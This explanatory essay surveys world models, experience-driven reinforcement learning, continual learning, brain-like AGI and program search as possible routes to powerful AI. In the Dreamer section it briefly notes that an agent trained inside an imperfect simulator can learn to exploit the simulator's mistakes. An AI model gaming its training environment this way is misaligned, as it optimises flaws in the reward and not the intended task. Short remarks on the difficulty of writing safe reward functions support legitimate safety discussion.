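Some world models generate video or 3D scenes for people to look at or walk around in. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents one that can turn a single photograph into views from any angle. Other world models predict what will happen as an abstract state, which they output as a vector instead of a picture. The term can also mean an internal simulator that an agent consults before it acts, which is the oldest of the three uses in AI. Google's *Ask a Techspert* credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term. Their agents learned to play simple video games partly by practising inside their own model of the game.

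A generator or an abstract predictor can serve as the simulator, but only if it takes actions as input and predicts their effects correctly. A realistic video of a falling cup doesn't help a robot choose what to do if the cup falls the same way whatever the robot does.

### How JEPA learns without predicting pixels

LeCun's own proposal, from 2022, is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA learns by predicting one embedding, a vector that represents an input, from another. The best-documented example is V-JEPA 2, a video model from LeCun's former laboratory at Meta (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

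Training starts with a video clip *y*. Software cuts it into small patches and removes some of them, which leaves a clip with holes, *x*. An encoder network *E* turns the patches of *x* into vectors. A predictor network *P* takes these vectors, along with markers Δ that give the positions of the holes, and guesses the vectors of the missing patches. A second encoder *Ē* processes the whole clip and supplies the correct answers. The loss is the distance between guess and answer at the missing patches:

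*L* = ‖*P*(Δ, *E*(*x*)) − sg(*Ē*(*y*))‖₁

The bars with the subscript 1 mean "add up the absolute differences", and sg is a safeguard explained below.

A model that had to fill in the pixels of a tree on a windy day would use much of its capacity on the position of each leaf, which nobody could predict. A JEPA can omit the leaves because its encoder determines what goes into the vectors. The model keeps what it can predict, such as the path of a moving ball.

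However, unpredictable details sometimes matter. A coin toss can decide a game, and an agent that leaves the coin out of its representation can't prepare for both results. If the encoder keeps the coin, a predictor that gives only one answer will tend to predict something between heads and tails. *VJEPA* (2026) instead has the model predict a range of outcomes and their probabilities. But *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, notes that researchers have so far tested this only in theory and on toy problems.

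Letting the encoder choose the representation also creates a loophole. Suppose it gives every clip the same vector, say all zeros, and the predictor always answers with zeros. The loss is then exactly 0, and the model has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 avoids it by making the answers hard to manipulate. The "stop-gradient" sg tells gradient descent to treat the answer as fixed, so training can improve the guess but can't move the answer towards it. The weights θ̄ of the second encoder then slowly follow the weights θ of the first:

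θ̄ ← *m*θ̄ + (1 − *m*)θ, with *m* slightly below 1.

This works in practice, though the all-zeros solution would still have a loss of 0. *LeWorldModel* (2026) closes the loophole in the loss itself. In the notation of *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), which uses the same method for robots, the loss is the average over the training data of

‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₖ), *g*(*a*ₖ)) − *E*(*o*ₖ₊₁)‖² + λ*R*(*E*)

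Here *o*ₖ is what the robot observes at step *k*, *a*ₖ is the action it takes, *g* turns the action into a vector, and λ sets the weight of the penalty *R*. The penalty is small when the embeddings of many observations form a round Gaussian cloud (a bell curve in every direction) and large when they are all at the same point, so collapse no longer minimizes the loss.

### Planning by scoring imagined actions

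V-JEPA 2 learned from over a million hours of internet video, but predicting the missing parts of a video doesn't teach a model what its own actions do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million weights, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The new predictor computes the next embedding from the current one and a movement of the arm.

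To give the robot a task, a person shows it a photograph of the finished result. The encoder turns the photograph into a goal embedding *z*_goal. For any sequence of actions *a*₁ to *a*_T, the predictor imagines the embedding *ẑ*_T that would follow, and the planner scores the sequence by how far that is from the goal:

score(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) = ‖*ẑ*_T(*a*₁, …, *a*_T) − *z*_goal‖₁

The planner looks for the action sequence with the lowest score. It samples 800 candidates at random, keeps the best, samples new candidates around those, and does this ten times. The robot carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then takes a new picture and plans again. The method uses no reward and no examples of the task.

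Assran and colleagues also trained Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, on the robot data and ran the same procedure with it. Choosing an action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2 and four minutes with Cosmos. *From Generation to Simulation* counts this as a 15-fold advantage, but V-JEPA 2 also scored ten times as many candidates in its 16 seconds, so it was about 150 times as fast per candidate. With Cosmos, the robot never managed to pick up an object and put it down elsewhere.

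### What the robots can do so far

The robot tests took place in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table gives average success rates over ten trials in each laboratory. Octo is a robot model that learned by imitating how people control robots.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
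| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

With only twenty trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The robot also had more help than the table shows. For picking and placing, people gave it two extra photographs of intermediate stages, and they tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked. In the comparison with Cosmos, the planner looked only one action ahead. Assran and colleagues explain that looking further is hard because the predictor's errors build up as it makes predictions from its own output, and because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

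These results also weaken the comparison with children. A million hours is about as long as 60 four-year-olds have been awake in total, yet a single four-year-old has learned to pick up a box in a sixtieth of that time. LeCun could fairly reply that V-JEPA 2's million hours were only video, whereas children spend those years handling things.

In October 2026, Meta published a successor with about a hundred times as much robot data. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors from 22 million to 8 billion weights on recordings from 12 kinds of robot, on top of a frozen encoder. They wanted to know whether world models have scaling laws like those of language models, and found that the prediction error follows

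*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* · *C*^(α − γ ln *C*)

where *C* is training compute and *E* is now the error that would remain with unlimited compute. They fitted the formula to models of up to 2 billion weights, and it predicted the errors of the larger ones well. In simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in a regular order. Models could move the gripper to a target after about 10²⁰ operations of training, move while holding an object after 3 × 10²⁰, and get around an obstacle after 10²¹. Pushing an object towards a target took 10²².

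On a real robot arm, with only a photograph of the final goal, the largest model grasped an object in 67% of trials, lifted it in 50%, and picked it up and placed it in 27%. π₀.₅, a robot model built on a vision-language model, placed objects in 53% of trials but never completed the lifting task. Zholus and colleagues suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. They don't consider the comparison fair, because π₀.₅ took written instructions instead of photographs.

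The largest RoboJEPA run used only about a sixth of the compute that DeepMind spent on Chinchilla in 2022, so training could be scaled up further. But the formula predicts that going from 10²² to 10²³ operations would only reduce the error on real-robot data from about 0.23 to 0.22, close to the floor, *E*, of 0.218. Combining longer imagined sequences in training with sharper images lowered that floor. Zholus and colleagues think further progress will need a larger and more varied supply of robot data. Robotics does not yet have a source of data comparable to what the internet provided for language models.

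Controlling robot arms is also some way from the work that defines powerful AI. LeCun's full proposal has a hierarchy of JEPAs, in which upper levels make coarse predictions over long periods and lower levels fill in the details. Such a system might plan a product launch the way V-JEPA 2 plans a grasp. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, is working towards this, according to Transformer. It had no research results of its own when it announced its funding in March 2026, LeMagIT reported in *Modèles monde*. In September, Michael Rabbat, who leads its work on world models, said it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report.

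Even with a hierarchy, the planner would still need an embedding of the goal. That embedding can't come from a photograph when the goal is a successful company or a proof that doesn't exist yet, so the system needs some other way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, such as a reward or a description in words.

### Practising inside a generated world

The Dreamer agents, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learn from a reward. Each agent learns a model of its environment and then practises inside the model, where mistakes do no harm. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4, which was trained on about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. The agent first learned to predict the next frame from the player's keyboard and mouse actions. It then improved its play by reinforcement learning inside the model, and did not play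 the real game until it was tested.

Dreamer 4's test was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes more than 20,000 actions when starting with nothing. It succeeded in 0.7% of attempts, and in 29% it got as far as an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds. The success rate is low by a human player's standards, but impressive for an agent that had never played the actual game before the test. The approach would suit robots, which break things when they learn by trial and error. But an agent that practises in an imperfect model can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

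Commercial generators are more general than Dreamer's model, but less is known about how well agents learn in them. World Labs, which AMD agreed to buy in September 2026, claims that its Atlas generator can produce a minute of consistent video, help to simulate robots' surroundings, and improve with more training compute. Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, lets a user move through a generated world and change it with typed instructions. *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, in The Indian Express, reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3. DeepMind admits that objects and details can still drift, especially in longer simulations or after several complicated edits, according to SMARTmania's *Genie 4*. Two minutes may be enough to practise picking up a cup, but an agent can't learn to run a warehouse in a simulation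 that doesn't keep the boxes' locations consistent.

### Do language models already have a world model?

The case for replacing language models assumes that they lack something world models have. The best-known evidence for this is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024). The researchers trained transformers only on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models became excellent at giving directions, and almost every turn they proposed was legal. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that the directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some of them running over others. When they forced a detour at just 1% of turns, the share of valid routes fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

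A model can predict almost perfectly on the usual routes without having an accurate map, so a high score on familiar problems is not enough to show understanding.

But these were small models trained only on taxi directions, and one of the study's results is evidence against LeCun's conclusion. Transformers trained on random wandering through the city handled detours much better than those trained on sensible routes, although their maps still had errors. The same architecture, trained on the same task of predicting the next turn, learned more of the map when its data covered more of the city.

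JEPAs have a similar weakness. In May 2026, David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero proved that a JEPA with the Gaussian penalty recovers the true variables behind its observations, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a Gaussian distribution and change in a certain regular way. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes their test on a simulated arm with two joints. The model's embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. If varied experience matters this much for both architectures, reinforcement learning may already be improving the world models inside language models, because training on its own attempts exposes a model to many mistakes.

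There is also direct evidence that transformers can build an internal model of what they read about. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a probe, a small separate network, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal vectors. The probe was wrong for only 1.7% of squares, compared with 26% for an untrained transformer. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the vectors to change the colour of a piece, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that ordinary language models encode latitude and longitude in their internal vectors for place names, although knowing where a place is doesn't enable a model to predict the effects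 of its actions there.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that the Othello transformer learned a world model. Her essay *LLMs and World Models* (2025) notes that researchers don't agree on what a world model is. It also discusses a later analysis in which the transformer seemed to track the board with many separate rules, each covering particular squares and situations. Mitchell suggests that people form compact, abstract models partly because their memory and attention are so limited. A network with billions of weights doesn't need such compact models and can store a "bag of heuristics" instead.

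Gary Marcus defines a world model differently in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025), as a lasting record, which the system keeps up to date and can consult, of the things in some part of the world. Chess programs and satnavs have one. He argues that language models don't, and points to models that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves. By his standard, generators whose objects drift aren't world models either.

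Mitchell and Marcus show that asking whether a system has a world model is too crude. The Othello transformer represents the board well enough to use it, and the taxi transformer represents the city well enough for ordinary journeys but not for detours. A better question for powerful AI is how far a system's predictions remain accurate when someone acts in a way the training data didn't cover. Nothing published so far shows that, outside the physical world, JEPAs do better at this than large language models. Language models can also work around the problem, since an agent that can write code can load a real street map and run a route planner instead of relying on a map in its weights.

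### A part of the current paradigm

World models may therefore become part of language-model systems instead of replacing them. In Genie 4, Google's language model Gemini already breaks the user's request into steps and checks the frames that Genie generates to see whether each step has happened. In a robotics demonstration that SMARTmania describes, Gemini wrote the steps of a task as captions, and Genie simulated a humanoid robot carrying them out in a game of draughts.

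Researchers are also combining JEPAs with language models. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system got some of the best results for its size on questions about video. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) lists two robot systems that combine JEPA-style prediction with pretrained vision-language models, although its own design doesn't use one. Such combinations would make it easier to specify goals, because a person could say what they want in words and the language model could turn it into something the planner can score.

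In these combinations, the language model can still control the planning and call the world model as a tool. That would let the current paradigm better predict physical outcomes while leaving most of the reasoning in words. LeCun instead wants planning to happen in the world model's embeddings, with language as one of several inputs and outputs. A JEPA-based planner would have to beat language-model agents at a long task that isn't about moving objects, such as managing a business over a simulated year, to show that his approach is the better route to powerful AI.

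## Could a system that learns from its own experience get there?

A planner that predicts outcomes also needs a way to tell which are good. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses reward for this. Today's language models go through RL after learning to imitate an enormous amount of human text, and this training ends before anyone uses them. Some researchers instead want an agent that learns almost everything from reward and from seeing what its actions do, and that never stops learning.

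### Learning before the reward arrives

Reward often comes long after the actions that earned it. A backgammon player gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and neither number shows which moves were good. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, the method Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto worked out in the 1980s, gets around this. The agent keeps an estimate *V*(*s*) of the total reward it can expect from each situation *s*, and corrects the estimate after every step:

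*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

Here *r* is the reward received during the step, *s*′ is the next situation, α is the step size, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The part in brackets is the TD error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it expects one step later.

Suppose a backgammon agent estimates its chance of winning at 0.50. Its opponent then leaves a piece exposed, and the agent rates the new position at 0.70. There is no reward yet, and γ is 1 for this game. The TD error is 0 + 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, so with α = 0.1 the estimate for the earlier position rises to 0.52. The agent has learned something mid-game, even if it later loses to bad dice. In the usual RLVR, a language model learns only after the final score, and every token of a successful attempt gets the same credit.

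The brain seems to do something similar. Transformer makes the stronger claim that the same algorithm powers our dopamine system. In Wolfram Schultz's experiments with monkeys in the 1990s, dopamine neurons behaved as a TD error would. They fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal meant juice was coming, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and they went quiet if the juice didn't come.

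### An actor, a critic and a model

In an actor–critic system, the actor chooses actions by giving each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates *V*. If the TD error after an action is positive, the result was better than the critic estimated, and training makes that action more likely. Model-based RL adds a world model, so the agent can also simulate actions without taking them.

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind presented in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020), has all three parts. One network turns what the agent sees into a vector *s*⁰. Two others work on that vector:

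(*r*ᵏ, *s*ᵏ) = *g*(*s*ᵏ⁻¹, *a*ᵏ)

(*p*ᵏ, *v*ᵏ) = *f*(*s*ᵏ)

The model *g* takes a simulated action *a*ᵏ and predicts the reward *r* and the next vector. The network *f* is both actor and critic, and gives probabilities *p* for the next action and a value *v*. Before each move in a board game, MuZero simulates 800 continuations, mostly along lines with high *p* and *v*. It is then most likely to play the move it explored most often. Training adjusts *p* towards the search's choices, *v* towards the game's outcome, and *r* towards the actual reward. The search chooses better moves than the actor does alone, so the actor always learns from a slightly stronger player.

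MuZero trained on no human games, and its model had to learn the rules. It still matched AlphaZero, an earlier program with the rules built in, at chess and shogi, and did slightly better at Go. It also set a record on 57 Atari video games, but it needed 20 billion frames of each one, more than ten years of play at normal speed. The method can work with much less data. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye and colleagues modified MuZero so that it reached a median score slightly above the human one on 26 games after two hours of play on each.

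### The era of experience

David Silver, who worked on MuZero and led the AlphaGo project, thinks this approach can work outside games. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that when the field turned to language models, it gave up agents' ability to discover their own knowledge. Agents like AlphaZero had this ability, but only in closed problems with an exact score. Language models gained breadth by learning from people, but Silver and Sutton think this also limits them to what people know.

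Their proposed agent would learn from one stream of experience lasting months or years, and would act through computers and laboratory instruments as well as conversation. Its rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure the consequences of its actions. An expert who scores cake recipes by reading them can only reward recipes they already recognise as good. If people bake the cakes and report how they taste, a recipe that no expert would have chosen can score highest. Silver and Sutton list dozens of other signals, including exam results, profit, energy use and carbon dioxide levels.

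No single signal captures what a user wants, so they suggest training a network to produce the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked into one number, which the agent then tries to increase. If the user is unhappy with the result, that feedback changes how the network combines the signals. A little human data would thus direct a large amount of learning that involves no human data. (Whether this would keep such an agent's goals in line with ours is a separate problem.)

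The case for training without human examples is that the data an agent generates improves as the agent does. In self-play, for example, the opponent gets stronger as the player does. Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago would have explained physics through spirits, and that more reasoning in the same terms would not have corrected it without experiments.

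That argument shows why an agent needs contact with the world, but not that it should start without human knowledge. An agent that begins with random keystrokes will practically never close a sale, so it gets no reward to learn from. Silver and Sutton's main recent example, DeepMind's mathematics program AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by people and then generated a hundred million more through RL. A proof can also be checked quickly, whereas a company may take years to succeed or fail. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that learning from physical trials takes time, and say this could slow AI's self-improvement.

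### Sutton's own design

Sutton's OaK architecture (short for "options and knowledge") starts with nothing. An option is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop, such as "walk toward the door until you reach it", and the knowledge is what the agent learns about where each option leads. In an MIT lecture covered by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that an agent can build a value function, a policy and a small model of the world, but that the world is too big for them. The agent therefore has to invent its own abstractions as it runs.

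The abstract of his talk at CSAIL, MIT's computer science laboratory, lists five steps. The agent creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of achieving it, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of what the solution does, and plans with that model. A household robot might create the feature "the door is open". It practises until it can open doors, learns that this takes ten seconds and leads to the next room, and can then use "open the door" as a single step in a longer plan. This matters because, with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for only 0.00004 of its value. If each option covers 100 steps, a planner has to chain only ten of them to reach that reward.

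Every part of OaK keeps learning, and each weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a 2025 talk by Sutton, presents the design as a way to put back on track an industry that has "lost its way". OaK is still an outline that draws on many separate pieces of research. Nobody has published results from a complete OaK agent on a task that language models also attempt, so comparing the two is not yet possible.

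### What the new companies have shown

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence", according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, which Fortune (2026) calls Europe's largest seed round ever. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is an investor. Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026) noted that the company had no established product. Its news since the funding round has been about resources. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*), and in September it confirmed a round of senior hires.

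Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded Oak Lab. They consider synthetic training data "a big mistake", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, started Core Automation to work on continual learning. None of these companies has yet demonstrated an agent that does office or research work better than a language model.

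The best recent evidence comes from Silver's time at DeepMind. *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2025) describes how a population of agents worked out their own learning rule instead of using one that people had designed. The rule beat all the existing ones on Atari and did well on games that were not used in the search. This supports Sutton's view that agents should learn how to learn, though the evidence again comes from games with a score.

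### What frozen weights cost

Silver and Sutton's programme depends on continual learning. A language-model agent that spends a month working on a company's software retains its findings only as text, because its weights don't change. Tworek contrasts this with people, who have no separate mode for learning.

Text can store much of what an agent learns. If an agent reads and writes 50,000 tokens an hour, a context of a million tokens holds 20 hours of work. After that, the harness has to summarise, or the agent has to save notes to files and look them up later. Notes work well for facts, such as which test fails on Mondays. They work badly for skills, because reading a page about negotiating doesn't make an agent good at it. A long context also means that each further token takes more compute, since the model attends to everything that came before. Still, Silver and Sutton's definition of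 RL explicitly includes adapting "in-context", with no change to the weights. By that definition, an agent that uses its notes to avoid last week's mistake is already learning from experience.

The obvious alternative is to keep training the weights during use, but this causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A network with two weights shows how. Let its output be *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and suppose it has learned to answer 1 when both inputs are 1, with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5. Now train it only on a new task, to answer 0 when *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0. Gradient descent lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged. The new answer is right, but the old one has dropped from 1 to 0.5. The network forgot the old task because it trained only on the new one. Training on a mixture of the two would have found *w*₁ = 0 and *w*₂ = 1, which solve both.

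Networks can also lose the ability to learn. Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, trained networks on a long series of image tasks in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as that of a network with no hidden layers. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, kept the networks able to learn by regularly resetting a few of the least useful units to random values. These experiments measured how well the networks learned new tasks, which is a different problem from keeping old knowledge.

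### Methods that update the weights in use

One way for a model to learn new facts is to write its own study material. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues gave a model a passage, had it write down implications of the text, trained it on them, and then asked it questions without showing it the passage. The model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly when trained on the passage alone, and 47.0% after RL had taught it to write more useful material. But as the model learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

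Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced that damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. They gave a model a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. When they trained all the weights on new facts, the model's score on older general knowledge fell by 89%. With their method it fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

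How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that RL causes less forgetting than imitation for the same gain on a new task. RL reinforces answers the model already gives some of the time, so it doesn't have to change the weights as much. This is encouraging for anyone who wants an agent to learn from experience after release.

Some developers already update their products based on what users do. In 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using rewards based on whether users accept the suggestions. It can release a new version and collect the data for the next one within two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and the rate at which users accepted them was 28% higher. The model learns from grounded reward on a large scale, but only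 for a narrow skill where the reward arrives within seconds.

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), Yuksekgonul and colleagues went further by continuing RL on an open-weight language model while it worked on a single unsolved problem, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. On a problem Paul Erdős posed about overlapping sets of numbers, the model lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. But the model is trained only for the problem at hand, and it starts the next one from its original weights.

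Weight updates therefore work today for particular facts, for a skill used in one product, and for one hard problem at a time. An employee learns all of these things at once, for years, without losing basic skills such as reading. No published method comes close to that, but the experiments don't suggest that transformers are incapable of it.

### Byrnes's brain-like AGI

People also learn from far less experience. A reporter for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving AI has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. Steven Byrnes takes this kind of gap as a sign that the brain has a better learning algorithm. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* describes the brain as running a form of model-based RL that nobody has invented yet.

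In Byrnes's view, the cortex learns the world model from scratch, while the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are much older and which evolution wired in detail, supply the reward. They make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and he thinks even the desire for justice comes from them indirectly. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. Byrnes notes that MuZero would act randomly forever if its reward were always zero, so a learning algorithm doesn't develop motives by itself. A programmer building brain-like AGI would have to write the reward function, and nobody knows how to write a safe one.

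The agent wouldn't need a body like ours. Byrnes gives the example of Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed Irish author who was quadriplegic all his life. The agent would learn from people, but not by imitating them the way language models do. If Alice hears something she doesn't understand, she says "huh?", whereas pretraining teaches a language model to repeat what it saw when it is in the same context. Children who grow up without a grammatical language will even create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. Byrnes thinks a language model trained without any language would never do this. Mordatch and Abbeel showed in 2017 that small networks rewarded for cooperating can invent simple codes with some grammar, so this seems to be a limit of imitation, not of artificial neural networks.

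Byrnes's case that the algorithm exists and is fairly simple rests partly on the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, each worth 2 bits, and the brain has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Even if all our DNA described the brain, it would hold only one bit for about every 16,000 synapses. The genes must therefore contain rules for growth and learning instead of a wiring plan.

However, 6 billion bits is about 750 megabytes, which is enough to encode a great deal of innate structure. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby believe the cortex comes with specialised modules, and Byrnes lists them among those who disagree with him. The neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly agrees with Byrnes.

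### How much computing does a lifetime take?

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to need about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². In *Foom & Doom 1* he says one gaming chip might need many months for a full training run, and researchers would more likely use ten data-centre chips for a couple of weeks. Ten such chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would do about 1.2 × 10²² in two weeks, so his guesses roughly agree.

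One can check them against the brain. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough, within a plausible range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Fifteen years of waking life last about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, which gives

10¹⁵ × 3 × 10⁸ = 3 × 10²³ operations.

A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* uses the same figure for a human lifetime and estimates that this much computing costs about $200,000 now and will cost $30,000 in five years. Byrnes's guess is fifteen times lower but well inside Carlsmith's range.

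Language models passed this mark long ago. DeepMind's Chinchilla used twice as much computation in 2022, and GPT-4 used almost 70 times as much. So if the estimate is right, the brain gets more out of each operation, at least for learning a job. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4 also learned more facts than any person knows.

The estimate also leaves out evolution. If our genes provide useful structure, a machine without it may need much more than a lifetime's compute. In her 2020 report on biological anchors, Ajeya Cotra estimated that evolution as a whole took about 10⁴¹ operations. That is a very loose upper limit, since evolution searches wastefully and everything it found has to fit into the genome. Another reader of Byrnes's essay thinks the compute needed may lie between the lifetime and evolution figures.

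Memory is another problem for Byrnes's claim about a single gaming chip. At one byte per synapse, the brain's synapses would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. His claim holds only if a brain-like system can run on a tiny fraction of those 100 terabytes.

### Is the brain's method simple, and is it better?

Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* doubted that there is one simple secret. Evolution improves a brain in small steps, and each step has to be useful. One reader concluded that the brain's algorithm probably combines many inventions, perhaps twenty, and that developers could find a few of them and still face years of work on the rest. Byrnes replied that such a system would do nothing impressive until it was almost complete, because language models would do everything better before then. Another reader compared this with copying a modern steam engine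 part by part. Engineers developed the engine through simpler versions that all worked, but a copy may not run until the last part is in place.

Other readers questioned whether the brain's method is much better than the transformer. One quoted the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that machine learning has "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The same reader noted that several newer architectures, such as Mamba, match transformers without clearly beating them, which suggests that scale matters more than design. Someone replied that these architectures may share a bottleneck because they all take the same general approach. The evidence so far fits both explanations.

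A reader who has modelled the basal ganglia, a part of the brain involved in choosing actions, thought the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. On that view, language models lack counterparts to the older parts of the brain, and AGI would look like a language model with some additions, much closer to today's paradigm than Byrnes expects. Byrnes doubts that additions would help much, because developers already know about TD learning and the brain's other familiar methods and use them where they are useful. He thinks the missing piece is in the cortex.

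## What do program search and symbolic reasoning add?

Steven Byrnes thinks language models lack a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, and Gary Marcus think the models lack a way to work with explicit symbols and exact rules, which is an old idea in AI.

In symbolic AI, people write facts and rules as code, and the program works out what follows from them. Programs of this kind, called expert systems, dominated AI in the 1980s. One of them saved a computer manufacturer tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). Expert systems lost ground because people had to enter every rule by hand, the programs didn't learn, and they failed in situations nobody had foreseen.

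Richard Sutton calls the moral of such failures the Bitter Lesson. As Transformer summarizes it, general methods that use a lot of computation usually beat attempts to recreate human thinking. But in his 2019 essay, Sutton counts search as one of these general methods, alongside learning. His lesson is therefore an argument against handwritten knowledge, but not against a program that searches for its own rules.

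### A puzzle solved by searching for a program

Program search, also called program synthesis or induction, looks for a short program that turns every example input into the matching output. Here is a tiny puzzle in the style of ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019. The numbers stand for colours, and a slash starts a new row.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 / 0 0 | 0 2 / 0 0 |
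| Example 2 | 0 1 / 0 0 | 2 0 / 0 0 |
| Test | 1 0 / 1 0 | ? |

Suppose the search can use three operations: *mirror* swaps left and right, *rotate* turns the grid a quarter clockwise, and *recolour* changes every 1 to a 2. It tries the shortest programs first. No one-step program gives the right output for example 1, but four of the nine two-step programs do. These combine *recolour* with either *mirror* or *rotate*, in either order. Example 2 rules out the two that use *rotate*, because they would move the coloured cell to the bottom row. The two remaining programs always give the same output as each other, and for the test grid that output is 0 2 / 0 2.

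A program that listed the two example outputs would also fit the examples, but it would produce no output for the test input. Preferring short programs makes the search more likely to find a rule that also works on the test input.

The trouble is the number of possible programs, which reaches 100⁶, or a trillion, with 100 operations and six steps. A neural network trained on many puzzles can predict which operations are promising. If it assigns the right operation a 30% probability at each step, it will produce the correct program about once in 1,400 tries. Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a company, Ndea, to develop this kind of guided search, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*.

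### Networks that propose and programs that check

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, from 2024, searches for proofs in Lean. A network suggests the next step and estimates how promising each partial proof is. A tree search extends the most promising ones, and Lean rejects invalid steps. Finished proofs become training data. For hard problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and trains on those. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest. However, people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and some solutions took up to three days.

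A year later, language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six new problems within the contestants' time limit, writing their proofs in ordinary English without a formal checker. The checker therefore wasn't necessary for problems at that level, but it matters more when a proof is too long for people to read, such as the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which runs to 76,000 lines.

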